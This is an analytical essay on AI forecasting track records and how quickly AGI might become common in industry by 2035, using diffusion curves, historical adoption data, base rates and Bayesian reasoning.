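In October 2026 Todd concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. He thought superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. He suggested that when a leader said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18. If developments take one to three times as long as leaders forecast, something they expect in five years could take up to 15.

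| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
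| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | about $65 billion |
| GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd's own record supports the verdict only moderately. Three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the two that missed were much too low. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. He gave just a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-class problem by the end of 2027.

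One reason to discount the verdict is that researchers design benchmarks to measure progress. They learn little from a test on which every system scores zero for ten years, so they choose tasks that AI can't do yet but might do soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that some AI systems have seen the test questions in training. There is no popular benchmark for calming an angry supplier or finding the cause of a strange noise in a pump. If AI is improving slowly at such tasks, hardly any of the scored forecasts would show it.

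Even when underlying progress is steady, forecasters are also likely to underestimate future benchmark scores if they expect them to rise in a straight line. Todd admits he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years, but someone who sees the first doubling and expects two more points every six months would predict 10%.

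The misses also share a cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the new one continued, he was too low on mathematics and programming for much the same reason. A standard formula shows how little such results add to each other. If *n* forecast errors have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

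*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ten errors and a correlation of 0.8, an assumed figure, this is only about 1.2. The forecasts since 2025 may therefore be close to a single large miss, although the contests of 2021 and 2022 make it harder to put the whole pattern down to one surprise.

Forecasts of little change in GDP and employment have held, but they were easy to get right. An economy rarely changes much in 18 months, and simply predicting no change did well in the 2022 tournament. Only a bold prediction would have failed by now. One online commentator said in 2025 that the AI agent Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, and nothing like that happened.

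Forecasts seem to have expected too little of what AI can do, especially in mathematics and programming, where people can check the answers. The evidence that they underestimated its effect on the economy is weaker. Revenue beat the forecasts, but that doesn't show widespread use, because a company can earn a great deal from a fairly small number of customers who use AI heavily.

### The forecasts closest to industry

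None of these groups made a forecast about industrial firms that has come due. The closest evidence in the 2022 tournament concerns two technologies outside AI, carbon removal and renewable hydrogen, which need factories, equipment and large investments. Participants expected far too much progress in both. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters thought that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts thought 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

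The same forecasters were therefore too pessimistic about software and too optimistic about heavy equipment. The evidence on heavy equipment is weak, because it covers only two climate technologies and both depend on government support. But installing AI in a steelworks involves both software and heavy equipment, so even if forecasters are again too pessimistic about the software, they may not be too pessimistic about the equipment.

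Physical tasks were also among the overdue milestones in the 2016 survey. Researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Alexander found that none could in 2023. Investment in robots has exceeded some forecasts, though that doesn't show that the robots are being used. The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, and calls this its worst recent miss.

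This record is a reason to move forecasts of AGI's arrival earlier, particularly those from surveys and superforecasters. It gives no comparable reason to assume a shorter adoption lag. Even if AGI arrives in 2031 instead of 2036, an eight-year lag would put common industrial use in 2039.

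## How long does a new technology take to become common in industry?

Industrial technologies have taken anywhere from about a year to more than half a century to become common. They spread fastest when they fitted into existing work and quickly paid for themselves, but could take decades when they needed new buildings or production lines. By these standards AI is spreading fairly quickly, at least if any use at all counts as adoption. AGI might spread faster still, because it could do much of the work of installing itself, but some delays would remain.

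### The diffusion curve

A few firms usually try a new technology first, others copy them once they see results, and growth slows when only reluctant firms remain. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is the year, *t*₀ is the year in which half of firms use the technology, and *b* sets how fast its use spreads. On this curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year, about 65% if *b* is 0.5. Going from 10% of firms to 90% means raising that ratio from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. Since ln 81 = 4.39, this takes 4.39/*b* years, or nearly nine years if *b* is 0.5.

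By the same arithmetic, if 1% of industrial firms use AGI in the year it goes on sale, reaching 30% takes 3.75/*b* years, because the ratio of users to non-users has to grow about 42-fold. For AGI to be common by 2035, *b* would have to be at least 0.75 if AGI goes on sale in 2030, and about 1.9 if it goes on sale in 2033.

### How fast earlier technologies spread

Hybrid corn is one of the fastest well-measured cases. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of American corn land planted with this higher-yielding seed. In Iowa, the share rose from 10% to 90% in about four years, so *b* was about 1. Alabama farmers started more than a decade later and took roughly twice as long. Much of their delay was due to the lack of a suitable hybrid, because seed companies had to breed separate hybrids for each region and began where they expected to sell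 the most. Once farmers could buy a suitable hybrid, they switched faster where the gain in yield was larger. They could also try a bag of seed on one field with the plow they already had.

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Edwin Mansfield followed 12 innovations, such as the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine, through large firms in coal, steel, brewing and railroads. The time between the first firm adopting an innovation and half of the firms having adopted it ranged from 0.9 to 15 years, with an average of 7.8 years. These were successful innovations in large firms, so the average for all new technologies and all firms would be longer.

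Mansfield found that firms moved faster when an innovation was more profitable and needed a smaller investment. His estimate for coal mining was

*b* ≈ −0.57 + 0.53*π* − 0.027*S*

where *π* is the payback period that firms required divided by the payback period the innovation offered, and *S* is its cost as a percentage of the firm's assets. If the cost is negligible and an innovation pays back twice as fast as firms require, *b* is about 0.5. If it pays back three times as fast, *b* is about 1, as fast as hybrid corn in Iowa. Twelve cases can't establish these numbers precisely, but they suggest that a cheap and very profitable AGI could spread through large firms in a few years without breaking any historical pattern.

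Factory electrification was much slower. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost 20 years after the first central power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Factories had been designed around a steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners often began by replacing the engine with one large electric motor, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the floor to suit the work, but this often required a new building.

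Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. This "adoption lag" ends when a country starts using the technology, not when the technology is common there. For software sold over the internet, reaching first use can take only days.

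Industrial robots are the most discouraging precedent. In *Automation and the Workforce* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues analyzed a Census Bureau survey from the late 2010s, nearly 60 years after the first robot was installed in a car factory. About 2% of American firms, employing about 16% of all workers, used robots. Fewer than one in ten manufacturers did. Robots had become routine in large car plants, but far fewer than 30% of industrial firms used them.

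### How many firms use AI in 2026?

The US Census Bureau has the longest series of frequent surveys on AI use. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In early October 2026, 24.6% of firms reported using AI in response to a broader question. This was slightly more than firms had expected. Over the winter and spring, between 20% and 23% had predicted that they would be using AI six months later, according to the Census Bureau. The survey's switch to the term "Super Intelligence" seems to have made little difference, as Kent Applied lists 24.2% for the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% for the next.

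Manufacturers use AI less than firms overall. Digit Software's *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, a vendor's analysis of the Census data, puts the share of manufacturers using AI at 1.8% in September 2023 and 13.9% in February 2026. These figures overstate the increase because only the second comes from the broader question. CBS News, citing Brookings, puts the share at about 9% in mid-2025, which is close to the rate for all firms at the time and about twice the rate for manufacturing in other reports of the Census data.

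In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. National figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) ranks manufacturing in the middle of the sectors for AI adoption. The most common use was analyzing written language, which 11.8% of firms did, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. A manufacturer could do that without using AI in production.

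McElheran and colleagues used an older, mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 American manufacturing plants and found that 22.8% reported some use of AI in 2021. Two years later, the business survey put manufacturers at 1.8%. The gap must reflect differences between the surveys, since industry can't have abandoned AI in two years. The plant survey asked about any use, while the later one asked about use in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The plant survey also counted plants instead of firms, which gives more weight to companies with many sites. When McElheran and colleagues weighted the plants by how intensively they used AI, the rate was far lower.

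### Any use and deep use

The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after its introduction, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that overall use of generative AI had grown faster than use of the computer or the internet, but that use at work had grown only about as fast as the computer's. These comparisons favor AI because people could try a chatbot for free on a device they already owned. AGI would have much the same advantage in offices but not in foundries.

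Only 9% of workers used generative AI every workday in late 2024. Later data show a similar pattern. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked workers which of ten important tasks in their occupation they performed and which they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it. But for most tasks, fewer than half of the people who did them used it, and the share never exceeded 70%. It was lowest for manual work and for work with equipment or directly with people.

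People who do the same task differ in how much they use AI, which is a reason to expect its use to grow even if the technology stops improving. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply generative AI to more tasks, perhaps because they only have to learn to use it once. If so, a planner who starts by using it for emails may later use it for delivery schedules.

Most firms haven't changed much to make use of AI. The NC Department of Commerce reports that, among American firms using it, 10.1% had replaced an employee's task with AI in the previous six months and 16.1% had replaced existing software or equipment. About half had done none of the things on the survey's list, which also included supplementing employees' work. In North Carolina, most firms using AI had made no operational changes for it, and firms used it less in production and supply chains than in sales and marketing.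 Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect larger but still modest effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

The table compares these speeds. The implied values of *b* assume that everyone eventually adopts.

| Technology | What is counted | Measured spread | Implied *b* | Years from 10% to 90% | Source |
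|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | Corn land | 10% to 90% in about 4 years | 1.0 | 4 | Griliches |
| Electric motors, US | Factory mechanical power | Under 5% to about 50% in 20 years | 0.15 | 30 | David |
| Any AI, US | Firms | 17.3% to 24.6% in 11 months | 0.50 | 9 | Kent Applied |
| Any AI, EU | Firms with 10 or more employees | 8% to 20% in 2 years | 0.53 | 8 | Inzonex |
| Generative AI, US | Work hours | 4.1% to 6.3% in about 18 months | 0.30 | 15 | FRED Blog |

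If American manufacturers adopt AI at the national rate of 0.50, the share using it would rise from 13.9% in February 2026 to more than 30% in early 2028. This includes any use of AI in any business function. Hours of AI-assisted work are growing much more slowly, and they are closer to what most people would mean by a common tool.

### Extending the trend to 2035

The median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. Combining that forecast with a share of 5.7% at the end of 2025 gives a rough projection for 2035. The ratio of assisted to unassisted hours is 0.057/0.943 = 0.060 at the start and, if the 18% applies to the end of 2030, 0.18/0.82 = 0.220 five years later. So

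*b* = ln(0.220 / 0.060) / 5 ≈ 0.26 a year

Over the next five years, the ratio would grow by the same factor of about 3.6, to 0.80. The share would pass 30% in the second half of 2033 and reach 0.80/1.80, or about 44%, at the end of 2035.

This projection is for AI assistance, not AGI, and doesn't depend on AGI arriving. It also covers all American work, so it doesn't show the share of industrial firms using AI.

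The 2035 figure also depends on the assumed ceiling. The formula lets the share approach 100%, but generative AI may never assist some work, such as carrying bricks. With the same two data points, the figure falls to about 36% if the ceiling is 50% of hours, and to 27% if it is 30%. The data can't show which ceiling is right, because the curves are nearly the same early on.

The starting data are also uncertain. AI CERTs dates the 5.7% figure to August 2025 rather than the end of the year, which would lower the result to about 42%. Extending actual growth since November 2024 instead of using the expert forecast would raise it to about 55%.

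Manufacturing data are too erratic for a separate projection. In the series by Bick and colleagues, which covers everyone who works in manufacturing, including office staff, AI assisted 3.4% of hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 5.9% in the first quarter of 2025. The share reached 7.1% in early 2026, then fell to 5.5% in the second quarter of that year. Growth over the whole period looks rapid if measured from the end of 2024, but there was none if measured from the following quarter.

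### Would AGI follow the old curves?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring gradual change, like electricity and the internet, whose effects depended on how people and organizations used them. They think use lags decades behind invention in work where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. A more capable system might avoid those mistakes, but a hospital would still need time to check that it did.

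Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will probably keep improving quickly but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such obstacles as permanent, and they ask whether regulators could speed up testing. Their position is sensible, but it leaves open how long the delay will be, since an organizational bottleneck could last three years or thirty.

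*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, calls the opposing view "technological determinism" and attributes it to many heads of AI companies, who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles to adoption. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular because people want it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for the essay's popularity doesn't affect how quickly a steelworks can change.

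A better argument for fast adoption is that companies could take on AI systems much as they already take on new workers, even if the systems aren't all-powerful. A new worker needs a manager, a login and some training, whereas electric motors required a new kind of factory. An AI system that can do a purchasing manager's job could use the same email and software as the person who did the job before. It could also connect itself to the company's systems and fix many of the problems that come up.

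AGI may also reach many firms as an update to a product they already use. If 10% of industrial firms already use AI in regular production and their supplier upgrades it to AGI, reaching 30% takes 1.35/*b* years. With *b* = 0.5 in both cases, that is 2.7 years, compared with the 7.5 calculated earlier for a 1% start. Electric motors and robots had no such head start.

The reasons firms give for not using AI also suggest that AGI would be adopted faster. In the North Carolina survey, the most common reason was that AI was "not applicable" to the business, followed by a lack of knowledge about what it can do. The plants that McElheran and colleagues studied most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use, followed by a lack of expertise. By definition, AGI would have far more uses and need less expertise from its owner. Cost might still deter firms, since a system can meet LEAP's definition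 of AGI while costing five times as much as human labor.

#### Plant equipment

Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits physical production best. If machines last 20 years and firms replace them only when they wear out, firms replace about 10% in two years and 25% in five. AGI that depended on new machines could spread only that fast, unless it saved firms enough to justify scrapping working equipment. But AGI could plan a factory's production or diagnose its breakdowns without new machines. Old equipment is therefore a bigger obstacle to AGI running the whole plant than to 30% of firms using it for something important.

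#### Certification and liability

AGI could speed up only part of safety certification. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside body to assess safety components that keep changing their behavior through machine learning. AGI could write the documents in an afternoon, but some evidence has to come from operating the equipment. To be 95% confident that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours without such a failure. That would take 34 years with one machine running nonstop, or about four months with 100 machines. A large manufacturer with many identical machines could therefore finish much sooner than a small firm with one unusual machine, unless the small firm can rely on somebody else's tests.

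Bick and colleagues suggest that responsibility and liability may also limit the use of generative AI in tasks involving care or safety. An engineer who would be blamed for a collapsed bridge has good reason to check the AI's calculations, and checking takes up some of the time saved. Suppliers could remove part of this obstacle by accepting liability in their contracts, probably first for work in which errors cost little.

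#### Data access

AI use among the plants in the McElheran study was correlated with newer digital systems, such as cloud computing, but not with older on-site computers. AGI could read old manuals and write software to connect old systems, so these systems should become less of a technical obstacle. Restrictions on AI use are harder to overcome. Clerical workers use generative AI less than the nature of their work would predict, and Bick and colleagues think compliance and privacy rules may be part of the reason. A defense contractor that forbids staff to upload drawings to a chatbot won't necessarily let them upload drawings to a more intelligent one.

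#### Computing supply and revenue

Every running copy of AGI needs chips and electricity, even though copying the software costs almost nothing. Suppose the available chips could do the work of 5 million people in the first year, and that capacity doubled annually. By the third year they could do the work of 20 million, while industry employs hundreds of millions of people worldwide. Factories would have to outbid banks, software companies and the AI developers themselves for this capacity. A shortage would most slow the firms trying to use AGI throughout their operations, since a firm that needs it for an hour a day requires very little computing.

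The revenue of AI companies is the best evidence that AI can spread faster than older technologies. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out, and no maker of robots or electric motors grew that fast. But American employers alone pay their workers more than $15 trillion a year, so the two companies' worldwide revenue is less than 1% of that. Their revenue can also grow without AI reaching new users, if the same programmers buy more. To learn how fast AI is spreading through industry, we would need to know how much of the revenue comes from manufacturers, builders, energy companies and trucking companies, and what they use AI for.

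## What probability do the base rates give for 2035?

Base rates give a probability of anywhere from about 1% to 65% that AGI will be a common industrial tool by the end of 2035, depending on the assumptions. The assumed arrival date of AGI affects the result most, followed by the adoption lag. The long record of failed predictions matters less than skeptics tend to assume.

### The outside view

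*Beware the ‘inside view’* describes a team that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led in the 1970s to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, everyone on the team estimated how much longer the book would take, and the answers centered on two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team finished eight years after making these estimates, a slip ratio of about 4.

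The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't thought of them when he made his estimate. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called his first approach the inside view, which starts from the details of the case, while the outside view starts from what happened in similar cases. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people tend to see each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point to adjust, and he admits that its great accuracy in his own story was a fluke.

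Construction planners routinely use the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Someone planning a $1 billion railway should therefore start from an estimate of about $1.45 billion, before considering anything special about the route. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

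Flyvbjerg says a reference class should be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. A new railway can be compared with past railways, but AGI in industry has no obvious reference class. None of the 15 predictions of human-level AI that had come due by 2012 was right. Perhaps one in eight of the Japanese topics due by 2009 had fully come true, and 38–39% of dated technology forecasts up to ten years ahead were roughly on time. A forecaster could defend any of these as a starting point, so the estimate ranges from near zero to almost 40% depending on the choice.

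### A starting estimate from past failures

A record of no successes doesn't mean that success is impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After ten failed predictions of human-level AI, the next one would have a 1/12 chance of coming true, or about 8%.

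The rule assumes that the trials are independent and have the same unknown chance of success. AI predictions aren't independent, because many of them rest on the same arguments. If the ten failures count as one, the rule gives 1/3. If 90 bloggers had repeated the prediction, bringing the total to 100 failures, it would give 1/102. The result therefore depends on how many people made the prediction, which doesn't affect how hard AGI is to build. The predictions also overlap in time. If human-level AI didn't exist by 1980, predictions of it for 1970 and for 1980 both failed.

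*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) avoids this problem by counting years of research instead of predictions. A prior is a probability assigned before considering the specific evidence. Davidson imagines a person isolated since AI research began in 1956, who learns only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI doesn't exist yet. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

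The method needs a first-trial probability, which is the chance that AGI would have arrived in the first year of research. If this is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version, after *n* years without AGI, the chance that it arrives within the next *h* years is

*h* / (*N* + *n* + *h* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2. With 64 years of failure by 2020 and 16 years to go, it gives a probability of 16/81, or 20%, for AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson considers this estimate much too high because *N* = 2 implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, and ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast.

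Tom Davidson prefers a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He based these values on several reference classes, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and well-known mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any year. With his central value, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 4%.

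A lower starting probability also makes past failures less informative. Davidson gives the example of a traveler who sees no rain in her first ten days in an unfamiliar country. If she first put the chance of rain on any day at 1/2, she should now put it at 1/12. If she started at 1/50, she should lower it only to 1/60. Similarly, 64 years without AGI reduce a yearly chance of 1/300 only to 1/364. The failures so far can't justify much pessimism by themselves, so someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely soon must have expected it to be extremely hard from the start.

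Counting calendar years leaves out the large growth in AI research. Davidson's central figure for 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The 8% happens to match Laplace's 1/12 after ten failures, but the argument for it is much better. Updating the calendar-year calculation to the end of 2026, with 70 years of failure and nine to go, gives a probability of 9/378, or about 2.4%, that AGI arrives by the end of 2035.

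Davidson's method is useful for making a forecaster's assumptions visible, though one commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, called it useless because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning. The commenter has a point, since research doesn't come in separate yearly attempts, and Davidson calls his arguments for the first-trial probability fairly weak. A larger limitation is that the method leaves out by design how capable AI has become, so it would give the same probability whether the best system of 2026 could prove famous theorems or could barely add.

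### How much should recent evidence change the estimate?

Bayes' rule shows how to adjust a prior. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 1/12 is odds of 1 to 11. If the evidence is ten times as likely when the claim is true, the odds become 10 to 11, which is a probability of 10/21, or about 48%. If the evidence is twice as likely, the probability is only about 15%.

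Impressive evidence can still have a ratio close to 1. If people with short and long timelines expected much the same benchmark scores, the scores barely help to decide between them. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Some people with long timelines expect scores to rise just as fast but think they are a poor measure of how well AI does real work.

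METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is better evidence, because people with long timelines were less likely to expect it, but even a modest risk of error would weaken it. To use invented figures, suppose such a finding had a 40% chance of appearing by now if AGI will arrive by 2035, and a 4% chance if it won't. The finding would be ten times as likely in the first case, and would raise a prior of 1/12 to about 48%. If there were also a 6% chance in either case that METR would report a doubling by mistake, the figures would become 46% and 10%. The ratio would fall to 4.6, and the same prior would rise to only about 29%.

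Forecasters who update on the years of fast progress but ignore the disappointing ones will predict too early a date for AGI. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* judged AGI before 2029 substantially less likely, because progress that year had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The evidence from autumn 2026 points toward an earlier date.

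People can also read the same evidence very differently. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2029 in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Most AI researchers saw the same early language models, but their combined forecast hardly changed until 2023.

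The most informative evidence for industry would probably come from messy work, where the goal is unclear, other people are involved and nobody can quickly check the result. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI managers run a real cafe and a real shop, handling staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. An AI system that ran a small factory well for a year would deserve a high ratio, because such a success is hard to imagine unless AGI is close.

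Most of the evidence concerns when AGI will arrive, and it shouldn't raise the chance of common industrial use by the same amount. If that evidence raises the chance of arrival by 2035 from about 8% to 48%, and industry has a one-in-three chance of adopting AGI in the time left, the chance of common use is about 16%.

### Combining arrival and adoption

The one-in-three chance in that example hides a lot, because industry would have eight years to adopt an AGI that arrived at the end of 2027 but only two if it arrived at the end of 2033. A better calculation treats each possible arrival year separately and adds the results:

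P(common by 2035) = Σ P(arrival in year *y*) × P(lag ≤ 2035 − *y*)

It also needs a formula for the adoption lag. A simple choice is

P(lag ≤ *x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*/*m*)

where *m* is the median lag in years. If *m* is 8, there is a 50% chance that AGI becomes common within eight years of arriving and a 75% chance that it does within 16.

Two sets of example timelines cover much of the disagreement about when AGI might arrive. Under the short timelines, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving at the end of 2027, 25% at the end of 2030 and 15% at the end of 2033, which is close to the AI Futures Project's expectations. Under the panel-like timelines, the chances are 3%, 4% and 5% at the ends of 2028, 2031 and 2034, roughly in line with the LEAP experts. The remaining probability, 10% in the first case and 88% in the second, is for AGI arriving too late to matter, or never.

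With short timelines and a median lag of eight years, the calculation is:

| AGI arrives at the end of | Chance of arrival | Years left | Chance the lag is short enough | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 8 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 2030 | 25% | 5 | 35% | 8.8% |
| 2033 | 15% | 2 | 16% | 2.4% |
| Total | 90% | | | about 36% |

Repeating this with other lags and with the panel-like timelines gives the chance that AGI will be common in industry by the end of 2035:

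| Median lag | Short timelines | Panel-like timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 65% | 6% |
| 8 years | 36% | 3% |
| 20 years | 17% | 1% |

Three years would be very fast, but it might happen if suppliers upgraded software that firms already use. Eight years is close to the average time Edwin Mansfield found that successful innovations took to reach half of large firms. Twenty years is closer to the pace of factory electrification.

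The probability depends most on when AGI arrives. Switching from the panel-like timelines to the short ones multiplies it by 11 to 13, while cutting the median lag from 20 years to three multiplies it by about four. For someone who already accepts short timelines, the lag is the main uncertainty, because it moves the probability from 17% to 65%. The lag hardly matters to someone who agrees with the panel, since the probability is then 6% at most.

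Someone who weights the two sets of timelines equally and expects a median lag of eight years would get a probability of about 20%. This is a reasonable position for an outsider who can't tell which group is right, though few people may hold it.

Most of the 36% comes from the possibility that AGI arrives by the end of 2027. If AGI has not arrived by then and nothing else changes, the figure falls to about 22%. A one-in-five chance of a deliberate pause that delays arrival past 2035 would lower the 36% to 29%.

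The lag formula probably overstates the chance of very fast adoption. With a median lag of eight years, it gives a 16% chance that 30% of industrial firms will use AGI within two years of its arrival. If only 1% of firms started using AGI in the first year, it would have to spread almost twice as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa to reach 30% in that time. The overstatement mostly affects the estimates for late arrivals of AGI, which contribute little to the total for the short timelines.

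The calculation also assumes that the lag does not depend on when AGI arrives, but a later arrival might shorten or lengthen it. Firms that have used ordinary AI for another seven years might adopt AGI faster in 2033 than in 2027. But a very early arrival would probably mean that AI had greatly accelerated research, and the same abilities might help firms install AGI.

### Doubling the forecast wait

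In past forecasts, industrial automation typically took about twice as long as predicted to become common, a slip ratio of about two. A 2026 prediction that AGI will be common in industry by 2035 implies a wait of nine years. As a rough check, doubling that to 18 years gives 2044.

The same correction has less effect on earlier forecasts. If someone expects common use by 2030, doubling the four-year wait gives 2034, which still meets the deadline. The correction therefore weakens forecasts that only just meet the deadline much more than forecasts of very early adoption. It would be odd, though, to trust a forecast more because it is more extreme, and very early forecasts need stronger evidence to begin with.

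It may also be a mistake to apply a single ratio to the whole wait, because recent forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, while older ones mostly overestimated how quickly factories would change. Suppose a forecast says AGI will arrive in 2030 and become common five years later. If AGI arrives in half the expected time but adoption takes twice as long, which is an ordinary delay, AGI arrives in 2028 and becomes common in 2038, three years later than forecast.

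### Multiplying many steps

A calculation with more steps can give a far lower probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all human work cheaply and at scale. They first asked whether the technology would be ready in time:

- Researchers develop the necessary algorithms: 60%.
- AI systems can learn nearly all tasks quickly enough: 40%.
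- Running them costs less than $25 an hour: 16%.
- Companies can make cheap, capable robots: 60%.
- Production of chips and electricity grows enormously: 46%.

The product is about 1%. They then gave a 38% chance that regulation, war, pandemics, a depression or delays caused by AI itself wouldn't derail progress, which lowered the final estimate to 0.4%.

This estimate is for transformative AGI, not for AGI in industry. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, says AGI by 2043 is much more likely than transformative AGI by then. Industrial firms could also use AGI widely for planning and design without cheap robots. The method still matters for the 2035 claim, because anyone can make that claim look very unlikely by listing enough conditions.

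Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Forecasters often don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough when they assume that the earlier ones succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* explains that people who only imagine several unlikely steps succeeding don't change their minds as much as they would if they saw it happen. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination, and each early victory was a sign that Silver had underestimated him at the later stages too.

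Suppose five steps toward AGI each have a 60% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But suppose they depend on how fast AI research goes. With fast research, which has a 50% chance, each step is 90% likely, and with slow research each is 30% likely. The average for each step is still 60%, but the chance that all five succeed is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

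Ignoring the shared cause would make the estimate almost four times too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied to the correlated-steps objection in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They said their 46% for chips and electricity already assumed success at the earlier steps and would otherwise have been much lower. So the objection is really that they didn't adjust enough, and the formula can't show whether they did.

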